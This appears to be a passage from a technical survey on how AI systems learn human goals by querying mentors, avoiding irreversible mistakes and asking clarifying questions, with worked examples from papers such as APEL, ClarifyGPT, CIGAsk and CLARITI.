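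If the system can design the tasks itself, it needs few questions. The paper's method constructs a task where, in every situation, the person can either stay or move to a neutral situation worth zero. It adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the situation must be worth at least 0.5 to them. The next task uses a different amount to halve the remaining range, as with the brightness of the photographs. Starting from values between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each value to within 0.01.

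The number of queries stays at seven whether there are ten situations or ten thousand, because each demonstration shows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the result less practical than it sounds, since a demonstration of ten thousand choices counts as a single query.

When the world sets the tasks, the system proposes a behaviour for each one, and the person steps in with a demonstration only if it is worse than the best by more than ε. The paper limits the number of these surprises. The system encloses all the surviving reward functions in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each of the *d* unknown weights, and acts as if the one at the centre were correct. Every surprise proves that the right one lies on a particular side of the centre, so the system can cut the ellipsoid in half and draw a smaller one around what is left. With ten weights the new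 ellipsoid is at least 4 per cent smaller than the old one, and the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

For ten weights and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1,065. The paper also proves that any method can face a number of surprises proportional to d log(1/ε), so a better method might lower the count, but it would still grow with d. The count is higher, growing roughly in proportion to d²/ε², if the person shows only one course of behaviour each time instead of a complete policy.

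The system may never learn the person's reward function. If the tasks stay similar, it learns how to behave in those and little else, which does no harm until the tasks change. Its surprises are real mistakes, so the bound suits an assistant whose errors the person can see and correct afterwards, rather than one that has to ask before it acts.

More recent work provides guarantees for comparisons, which are easier to collect than demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose pairs of trajectories in batches, so that several people can answer at once, and prove that the learned behaviour approaches the best possible. For language model answers, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the number of labels needed that depends on the specific problem rather than the worst case. The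 bound's main term is close to the fewest labels any method could need, as long as no choice is too one-sided.

Such bounds describe how the number of questions grows, but finding the actual number takes an experiment. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulated a person working with a robot and counted the comparisons needed for the learned reward to predict 90 per cent of the person's preferences. Choosing questions at random took 958 comparisons, choosing them by information gain took 563, and a rule called boundary lookahead took 413. Information gain lost its advantage as the number of dimensions increased, and in the largest test it needed more questions than random choice. Without the pairs that the person valued almost equally, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions, so most of the 413 went into distinguishing those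 close options.

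## Asking before an irreversible mistake

A learner that is allowed one or two mistakes can ask far fewer questions, but some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose an agent has two actions that nobody has tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can only find out which action is which by trying one, and by then it is too late to switch. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with two worlds that differ only in which action leads to a trap, so any algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

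Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that the agent can recover from any mistake or that it starts afresh after each attempt. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game. Many learners whose guarantees depend on them explore at random and, as Kosoy notes, eventually enter every trap they encounter, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

A *mentor* lets the agent find out about an action without trying it. When the agent asks, the mentor shows the action they would take in the current situation. The mentor doesn't need to recognise every dangerous plan. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that people may fail to see that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if we would trust them never to carry it out themselves. The agent still has to work out whether to ask before it acts.

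### Multiplying the risks

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a series of situations and either acts or asks for help in each. Its payoff in a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. A surgical robot with a payoff of 0.999 in every operation has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand of them safely, despite its high average payoff.

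*Regret* here is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's, and the aim is for it to approach zero as runs get longer. Because the agent is compared only with the mentor, the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is careless. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's demonstrations.

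It can only apply a demonstration to a new situation if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call this premise *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two situations, each described by *n* numbers, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. The mentor's action in x is m(x), the payoff of action a in x is μ(x, a), and L is a constant. If L is 1 and two road scenes are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one scene to the other changes the chance of a catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

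### Why a few questions may not be enough

Even with this premise, an agent that asks questions in a vanishing share of its rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

For example, let each situation be a random number between 0 and 1, and let L be 1. Divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by coin toss, is perfectly safe. The other is harmless at the section's edges, but its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating the premise, so a demonstration in one section gives no information about which action is safe in its neighbours.

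An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It can only guess in those sections, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of causing an irreversible mistake, so the agent's chance of finishing the run without one is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, each wrong action would be so close to harmless that an agent that was always wrong would still have about a 78 per cent chance of getting through. With fewer than 1,000, the agent could ask about every section. As runs get longer and questions rarer, there is always a suitable number.

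### When the mentor's behaviour is learnable

The example works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's (realizability again), and that this class is simple enough to learn in a world without catastrophes. If the situations come from probability distributions that are not too concentrated, a finite VC dimension is enough. If an adversary can choose every situation, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The class of single cut-offs on a continuous brightness scale has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can always pick a brightness between the closest known cases on either side of the cut-off.

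The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. Give a weight to each policy the mentor might be following.
2. In a few rounds picked at random, ask the mentor, and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it recommends.
4. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If it is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the action.

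The first three steps limit how often the agent picks the wrong action, and the fourth limits the harm when it does. If a wrong action passes the check, the mentor took the same action in a nearby situation, so the extra risk is at most L times the set distance. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question then approach zero as runs get longer.

### Actions with lasting consequences

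In this first model, the agent is judged only on the situations it encounters. This standard would be far too lenient in Heaven or Hell, because once the agent is in Hell, all its actions are equally bad, and it would count as doing as well as anyone could.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) therefore let the mentor and the agent start from the same place and follow separate paths. Each action now influences the next situation, nobody resets the agent, and it may be unable to return to earlier situations. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has regret almost as large as the mentor's total reward. The premise is now that an action borrowed from a similar situation leads to nearly the same chances of what happens next.

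An algorithm much like the earlier one still works. The proof splits the regret into how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in those situations. Roughly, if all the agent's deviations add up to a 1 per cent chance of leaving the mentor's course, it loses about 1 per cent of the total reward. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero, even though a single mistake can ruin everything.

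The agent becomes self-sufficient in the sense that it asks in an ever smaller share of rounds. The total number of questions can keep growing, whereas a KWIK learner has to keep to a fixed limit. Over T rounds, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where *n* is the number of dimensions, that is, of numbers needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, this gives:

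| Dimensions | Rounds with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run at which this falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent needs enough demonstrations to cover the space of situations, and that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixels, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an agent that compares raw images. Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected beforehand could improve the figures considerably, since their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking.

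Sometimes no mentor is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can do nothing instead of asking. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and in each round it either follows the policy or abstains. It can learn to do well if it can explore cautiously outwards from familiar situations, but not if every situation it meets is far from anything familiar. The paper's bound also depends exponentially on the number of dimensions. Doing nothing also has to be safe, which it isn't for a surgeon halfway through an operation.

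### Bayesian alternatives

Earlier methods, including Kosoy's and Cohen and Hutter's, used belief updating instead of a distance between situations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents another of these methods, for an agent that imitates a mentor and has no rewards.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | How asking declines |
|---|---|---|---|
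| Kosoy | Finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions; a mentor who never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | Close to the best possible reward | The number of requests grows as the fourth root of the planning horizon |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and the mentor's policy are each on a list, which may be infinite | At least the mentor's reward in the long run; probably no unprecedented events | The chance of asking goes to zero, at an unknown rate |
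| Cohen and colleagues | The mentor's policy is on a list, which may be infinite | Behaviour that approaches the mentor's; extremely unlikely events stay unlikely | The chance of asking goes to zero, with a limit on the sum of its cubes |

Kosoy's agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether any surviving hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the mentor act instead. If none does, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters a trap. The agent can end up performing much better than its mentor. The mentor may waste most of their time, as long as they stay safe and occasionally take the best action.

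Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers the most probable models of the world that together cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. Suppose a certain event has never happened. One model matches the truth exactly, except that all rewards drop to zero forever once the event occurs. The agent's observations can't count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes it into account and avoids the event. If every plan looks hopeless under these models, the agent asks the mentor.

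The designers don't have to think of the event in advance. It only has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. But this protection also prevents harmless new events, and it may require extreme pessimism. If the agent initially gives the true world a probability of 1 per cent and the model with the zero rewards a probability a thousand times smaller, it must be 99.99999 per cent pessimistic for the theorem to guarantee a chance of failure below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the method is intractable unless the models are very simple.

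The imitator is easier to compute. It takes the most probable models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model gives braking a probability of 70 per cent and steering 30 per cent, and another gives them 40 and 60, the imitator brakes 40 per cent of the time, steers 30 per cent of the time, and asks the mentor the remaining 30 per cent.

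In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, starting with about half a million models of the travel agent it was imitating. Over 20 runs, it needed help with an average of 487 recommendations out of roughly 12,300, and no client left. The proven guarantee is much weaker. With the toy example's settings, the bound on bad events is informative only for events whose probability under the mentor has more than a hundred trillion zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The method assumes realizability, meaning that one of the imitator's models matches the person exactly, although no computer model of a person will. Someone also has to choose well how improbable a model can be before the imitator ignores it.

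*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a more recent and simpler way to make the agent pessimistic. The real rewards stay between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward could be a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects to gain little from an untried plan and believes it might be disastrous. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops below a threshold, and at random times so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

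Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen prove how fast the agent's shortfall against the best of several mentors grows. Over T steps, it grows roughly as T^(2/3). The agent also avoids being the first to trigger any sufficiently simple event. But if it discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step, the schedule for random takeovers still leaves a mentor in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and about 4 per cent around the trillionth. The theory also relies on a prior that no computer can calculate exactly.

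### An agent that asked too late

The theorems assume either that the right hypothesis is on the list or that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a trained network can recognize unfamiliar situations. It used CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to go right instead of getting the coin. The mentor was a second agent, trained with coins in random places. At each step, the first agent could ask the mentor for an action.

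The researchers first let the agent ask when it was unsure what to do, and tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities it gave to its actions. All five raised the number of coins it collected over 1,000 levels, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what differed from training.

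This makes sense if the agent had only one hypothesis about its goal. If that goal was "go right", the agent would know what to do at the coin but not at the wall. It was confident at the coin, where it mattered, just as the brightness classifier was when shown a tank under heavy cloud.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a program that detects unusual inputs. It did slightly better than the uncertainty measures when given the screen and clearly better when given the agent's internal representation of the screen. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the second version and significantly better than all five uncertainty measures. Random questions probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

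To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs directly on levels with moved coins, which a fair test wouldn't allow. Both learned when to ask and did far better than every other method. The first was given the screen, and asked in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second was given only the agent's internal representation. It asked in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's internal representation apparently didn't include the coin. Training had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end, which it could do without detecting the coin.

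A larger test suggests that the difficulty is not limited to one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent could hand over control and take it back, and each request reduced its score. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19, a program trained on the test conditions did substantially better than the best realistic method. Danesh and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the methods' simple rules, such as asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold.

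The detector of unusual inputs had looked promising in CoinRun, but it did significantly worse than simple confidence measures in 10 environments. So there is no reliable way yet to decide when such an agent should ask. The mentors in both studies were programs that had mastered the test conditions or followed rules written for the task, so the results may overstate how much a human mentor could help.

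### When similar situations differ in what matters

The premise of local generalization fails if two situations look alike but differ in something the person cares about. Plaut and colleagues discuss two X-rays, one with a 3 millimetre spot and the other with a 3.1 millimetre spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, the premise could fail for a description that records only the size. They reply that a better description would place the two X-rays far apart, and that the premise only requires some such description to exist.

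This makes the premise more plausible, although it is also harder to apply. The agent must know how far each new situation is from earlier ones under that description, even though it doesn't need the description itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this knowledge to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

Suppose the records of two patients are identical except that the second has refused treatment, and the agent's distance measure puts them 0.01 apart. Treating the first patient is right and treating the second is unacceptable, so the payoff drops from 1 to 0. The premise can hold only if L is at least 100, which makes the bound on regret a hundred times weaker than if L were 1. If the measure ignores consent, the distance is zero and no value of L is large enough, so the agent would treat the second patient without asking because the case looks familiar.

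Something similar seems to have happened in CoinRun. The coin takes up very few pixels, so moving it hardly changes the picture. The agent's internal representation apparently didn't include the coin.

This kind of agent needs the premise. Without it, a single wrong action could be fatal however similar the situation was to an earlier one, and Plaut and colleagues prove that catastrophe is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the mentor's policies are simple. Cohen and Hutter's pessimist doesn't need the premise. If the mentor has never treated a patient who refused, treating one would be an unprecedented event, and the agent would avoid it however similar the records were. But the refusal has to appear in the records, and the agent needs far more computation than anyone has.

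More varied training can help an agent notice what matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a CoinRun agent with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and it then found coins anywhere in the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents ran past the coin less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins. Presumably these agents could no longer do well in training without noticing the coin. But the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. Similarly, someone would have to know that consent matters before collecting records in which it varies.

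## How language models turn rival readings into a question

A language model is trained on a lot of text about patients who refuse treatment, so it can mention consent even if no one has collected records in which consent varies. This makes it a promising source of goal hypotheses when the ambiguity is in a sentence. For example, "Tidy the shared folder" is an *underspecified instruction* because it leaves out something the assistant needs to carry it out as intended. Each way of filling that gap is a possible reading.

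A system can generate rival readings by *sampling*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model given the same instruction twenty times can interpret it in several ways. The model can also ask its question in words ("Should I delete the old drafts?"), where a robot might have to show someone two movements. But the probabilities are harder to trust, because a reading that turns up in half the samples may be what people mean much more or less than half the time.

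Researchers have used sampled readings to detect when a question is needed, to choose which question to ask, and to train models to ask without first doing either calculation.

### Comparing what sampled programs do

Sampled programs are easy to compare because a computer can run them. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses this to let people choose between database queries they can't read. Its system, APEL, takes a request in English and has Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, write many candidate SQL queries.

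One request was "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." A name-matching query lists the first names of dog owners and the first names of cat owners, and returns the names on both lists. A student-matching query finds the students who own both animals and returns their first names. Even a programmer could miss the difference, but a tiny table exposes it. This one adds a third student to the paper's example:

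| Student | Pet |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |
| Ben Carter | Dog |
| Ben Carter | Cat |

The name-matching query returns "Alice, Ben" because each list has an Alice. The student-matching query returns only "Ben". The user sees the request, the table and both results, and only has to say which result is right.

APEL then updates its beliefs. Suppose Codex wrote the name-matching query in 60 per cent of its attempts and the student-matching query in 40. In its simplest version, APEL assumes that a person answers correctly 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. With three options on the screen (the two results and "none of the above"), the right one then has an 80 per cent chance and each wrong one 10 per cent. If the user picks "Ben", the probability of the student-matching query rises from 40 per cent to

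0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 84 per cent.

A similar answer about another table would raise it to 98 per cent. APEL stops once a query passes 90 per cent or the person has answered three questions.

To find a table that is both small and revealing, APEL generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest information gain. It then deletes rows a few at a time while trying to preserve the gain. The tables in the user study had about eight rows on average, compared with more than 33,000 in the sample databases that came with the requests.

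Eleven university students with no experience of SQL worked through 240 requests. They picked the right result only 72 per cent of the time, but by combining several people's answers with Codex's predictions, APEL chose the right query for 75 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Codex alone. The database experts who originally wrote queries for these requests also got 75 per cent right. Two of the researchers had used APEL to establish the correct queries, so the comparison may slightly favour APEL.

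The right query was among the candidates for only 88 per cent of the requests, so the score could not have exceeded that even if every answer had been correct. Some requests also stayed ambiguous because the students were interpreting someone else's words. One request asked how many friends Kyle has, and if a table contains two Kyles, only the person who wrote the request knows which one they meant.

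ClarifyGPT asks the author of the request, and asks in words. As Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, describe it, the system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a few test inputs for the requested program, and simple changes, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, turn these into many more.
2. The model writes several programs for the request, and the system runs them all on the test inputs.
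3. If all the outputs match, the system treats the request as clear and delivers a program.
4. If they differ, the model compares the programs, works out what in the request could have caused the difference, and asks about it.

For the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", one program might turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and another into 3, 2, 1. The model would then ask whether the order should be ascending or descending. The answer applies to every list, whereas a choice between two outputs reveals the rule only indirectly. But the user has to understand the question, which APEL's users didn't have to do.

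When ten people answered its questions, ClarifyGPT raised the share of short programming tasks that GPT-4 solved at the first attempt from 70.96 to 80.80 per cent. The check in step 3 can fail in the same way as the ensembles that all learned to recognise sunshine. If the user wants descending order but every sampled program sorts in ascending order, the outputs match and the system doesn't ask a question.

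### Scoring questions against sampled readings

A difference between programs shows that a question is needed, but an instruction can be open in several ways at once, and some questions settle more than others. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have the model sample the questions as well:

1. Sample a set of solutions that fit everything the person has said so far.
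2. Sample a handful of possible questions.
3. Work out how each solution would answer each question.
4. Score each question by its information gain.
5. Ask the person the question with the highest score.
6. Add the answer to the instruction and start again.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on a game in which the model has to guess which animal the other player is thinking of. The model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far and proposes five yes-or-no questions. A question scores one bit if the answer is yes for ten of the animals, but 0.29 bits if it is yes for only one. Questions with more possible answers can score higher. "Which of these twenty is it?" would score 4.3 bits, but the person would have to read the whole list. The researchers recommend questions with few possible answers that split the solutions evenly.

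The method assumes that each solution gives exactly one answer to each question. This makes the term in the information-gain formula that measures the person's indecision zero, so a question that nobody could answer can score as high as an easy one. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat wrong answers and "I don't know" as random noise and leave them out.

In the game, questions chosen this way led to the right animal sooner than questions the model simply thought of or picked as the best of five it had written. This seems to be because models are better at producing solutions than at judging which question would distinguish between them. The advantage was much smaller for the more capable of the two OpenAI models in the main comparison. Both are now old, so the advantage may be even smaller for newer models.

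The scoring worked best when it counted all 20 animals equally. Weighting them by the model's probabilities made the questions significantly worse, presumably because the animals it rated most likely were often not what the other player had in mind. Asking the model for a "diverse and representative" list also helped. This request is a simple counterpart to the training penalty that kept the heads of DivDis different from one another.

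In a second test on programming tasks, the questions were test cases. The system either proposed an output for the user to confirm or asked what the program should return for a given input. After four questions, the programs passed more hidden tests when the system had used information gain to choose the questions. A language model answered the questions about animals and a correct program answered those about code, so no people took part in either experiment.

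### Moving the calculation into training

With 20 solutions and five candidate questions, the system has to work out 100 answers before it asks anything. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this computation in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* by using information gain as a reward during training. They train a small language model, the clarifier, to watch an AI agent that uses software tools to handle simulated customer service requests. After each tool call, the clarifier can ask the customer a question or stay silent.

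The training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different responses and a reward makes the better ones more likely in future. In training, the true goal G is known, so the reward can measure how much an exchange helped the model to predict it:

R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far, Q is the question, A is the customer's answer, and L is the length of the goal in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing. By the 200th training step the average reward was about 0.15, so a typical exchange made each token of the true goal about 16 per cent more probable.

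In training, the simulated customer reveals a detail only when the clarifier asks a specific, relevant question. If it revealed the goal in response to "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would get a high reward for a generic question.

The trained clarifier raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. Most of the improvement came from 50 airline tasks, where the average gain of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent. One agent succeeded in 15.4 per cent of tasks without clarification and in only 18 per cent when Deng and colleagues gave it the customer's full intentions at the start, so most of its failures had causes other than not knowing what the customer wanted.

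### Learning when to ask and how

A model can fail by asking about everything, by asking about nothing, or by asking at the right time but too vaguely. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) illustrates the last failure with a financial table covering 2018 and 2019. The user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" One model, told only that it may ask clarifying questions, requests "more context". The user rephrases the question, and the model gives a wrong figure. A model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and gives the right figure.

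CIGAsk adds two signals to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. *Counterfactual information gain* grades how the model asks:

IG = log P(y | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(y | the same conversation without it)

Here y is the correct answer, and the probabilities come from a copy of the model that training doesn't change. Suppose this copy gives the 2019 figure a probability of 40 per cent without the reply and 80 per cent with it. The gain is log 2, or about 0.69, and the method multiplies it by 0.3, so the question earns about 0.21. A request for "more context" that leaves the probability at 40 per cent earns nothing.

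The *asymmetric ambiguity bonus* teaches the model when to ask. It relies on human labels that mark each training question as ambiguous or clear:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model therefore loses 0.6 if it stays silent instead of asking about an ambiguous question, and 0.3 if it asks a needless question instead of staying silent.

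To see what each signal contributes, Li, Wu and Meng trained versions without them. The answer score measures the overlap with the correct answer and has a maximum of 1:

| Signals used in training | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
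| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Without the bonus, the model rarely asked. Its questions also failed about twice as often, sometimes because it wrote a plausible reply itself instead of waiting for the user. Without the information-gain signal, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

When the model in training graded its own questions, as in Deng and colleagues' method, instead of a frozen copy grading them, the answer score fell to 0.607. A likely reason is that the grading standard shifted whenever the model changed, although Deng and colleagues report steady improvement without a frozen copy.

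Despite its high answer score, the model often asks for clarification unnecessarily. Only about 16 per cent of the questions in this data set are ambiguous. If the model asks for clarification on about 87 per cent of those and 26 per cent of the rest, roughly three in five of its requests are needless. On ordinary trivia questions, it asked only about 6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o simulated a user who knew exactly what they wanted and never lost patience, and real users may be less cooperative.

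### Asking what the user can answer

The financial question lacked a single fact, the year. A bug report may lack the error message, the steps that trigger the bug, the version number and a description of the correct behaviour, all at once. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied how to choose among such gaps. They took real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests can check each repair, and had GPT-5 rewrite them with some information removed. An AI agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent as a result.

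They then estimated how much each type of information contributed to success. Details of the error contributed most, followed by guidance on the repair, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative. They also compared questions users could answer with ones they couldn't. A user can answer "Share the stack trace" by copying and pasting the program's record of where it crashed. "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the software's inner workings, which someone reporting a fault has probably never seen.

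These findings became the reward for CLARITI, a small model that asks all its questions before the agent starts work. Each set of questions goes through four checks, which count equally:

1. How many of the questions ask for something the report doesn't already contain?
2. How many are specific to this report, rather than near-copies of one another or of questions about other reports?
3. How many can the user answer?
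4. How much does the requested information usually contribute to success?

A set that fails a check earns nothing and isn't put through the remaining checks. This order prevents the simple trick of asking a question whose answer is already in the report. Such a question is very easy to answer, so it would do well on the third check if the first didn't reject it.

The final test used 250 reports, with simulated users who took their answers from the original versions:

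| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so their success rates are about the same, but it asked 41 per cent fewer questions. Of its questions, 26 per cent were about details of the error, compared with 10 per cent of GPT-5's. On one report, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked no questions.

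Without the reward for answerable questions, the model solved 24.4 per cent of tasks, hardly more than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as rarely and still raised the success rate to 29.6 per cent.

Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only about 37 per cent of the time, under a narrow definition that requires the original report to contain the answer. A real user could often find a missing answer by running a command, or might have forgotten something the report mentions.

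### When samples differ for other reasons

Two answers can differ even when the instruction is unambiguous, which is a problem for all the methods that compare samples. A model that doesn't know when a minor battle took place may give a different year each time, although the question is clear. Likewise, two of ClarifyGPT's programs may give different outputs because one has a bug. Kobalczyk and colleagues accept that a model's uncertainty doesn't prove that the task is ambiguous. They add that the answers to a model's questions may improve its programs even when the task is clear, because extra examples help the model. Higher success rates after a question are therefore weak evidence that the instruction was ambiguous.

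*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) proposes measuring ambiguity by comparing readings of a question instead of answers to it. For "When did the series The Office end?", a model might write three clarified versions, about the US series, the American series and the British series. A second step groups the first two, which mean the same thing, leaving two readings. An optional third step estimates how likely each reading is. The measure of ambiguity is the entropy of the readings, which can be calculated without knowing when either series ended.

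They prove that in the ideal case, where each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer, the answers add nothing to this measure. Outside that case, the answers can mislead. A model's guesses can make a clear question look ambiguous, and an ambiguous question can look clear if every reading gets the same answer. For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire, and the same building may be the tallest either way.

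Whether that last case is a mistake depends on what the user asks next. Like the gardener who could weed the vegetable bed under either interpretation, a system that only has to name the building has no reason to ask. But if the user then asks about its height, the two readings lead to different answers. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that answers may be the better guide when only the immediate reply matters.

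In these tests, readings were a somewhat better guide to ambiguity than answers and took much less computation. The tests measured how often a randomly chosen ambiguous input scored higher than a randomly chosen clear one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Averaged over three data sets, the best method based on readings reached 63.34 per cent and the best one based on answers 60.85. Removing the noise from the answers therefore solves only a small part of the problem. A model also has to produce the right readings, and it can miss some or invent others.

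### Readings the model doesn't know

A model can't sample a reading it has never come across. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, give the example "Who won the national championship?" A model that knows about championships in many sports may notice that the question is incomplete, while one that knows about a single championship may simply name the winner. They call the ambiguity that a particular model can detect *perceived ambiguity*, and use it to select training examples:

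1. Find the questions that the model handles wrongly.
2. Have the model rewrite each one to be more specific, and measure how much less uncertain it is about the new version.
3. If its uncertainty falls by more than a set amount, treat the question as ambiguous for this model, and train the model to point out the ambiguity.
4. Train it further to prefer such responses over a single confident answer.

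On unfamiliar data sets, this approach scored up to 17 points higher on a standard accuracy measure than training on all the human labels, and it used at most a third of the examples. A plausible reason is that a model can't learn much from the label "ambiguous" on a question it interprets in only one way.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) separates *world ambiguity*, which covers all the valid answers to a question, from *model ambiguity*, which covers only those a given model can supply. For "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", the answer is Sterling Holloway if the user means the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson if they mean the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film has one answer to give, so the question is not ambiguous for that model. In the paper's tests, larger models could supply more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell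 well short of the full set.

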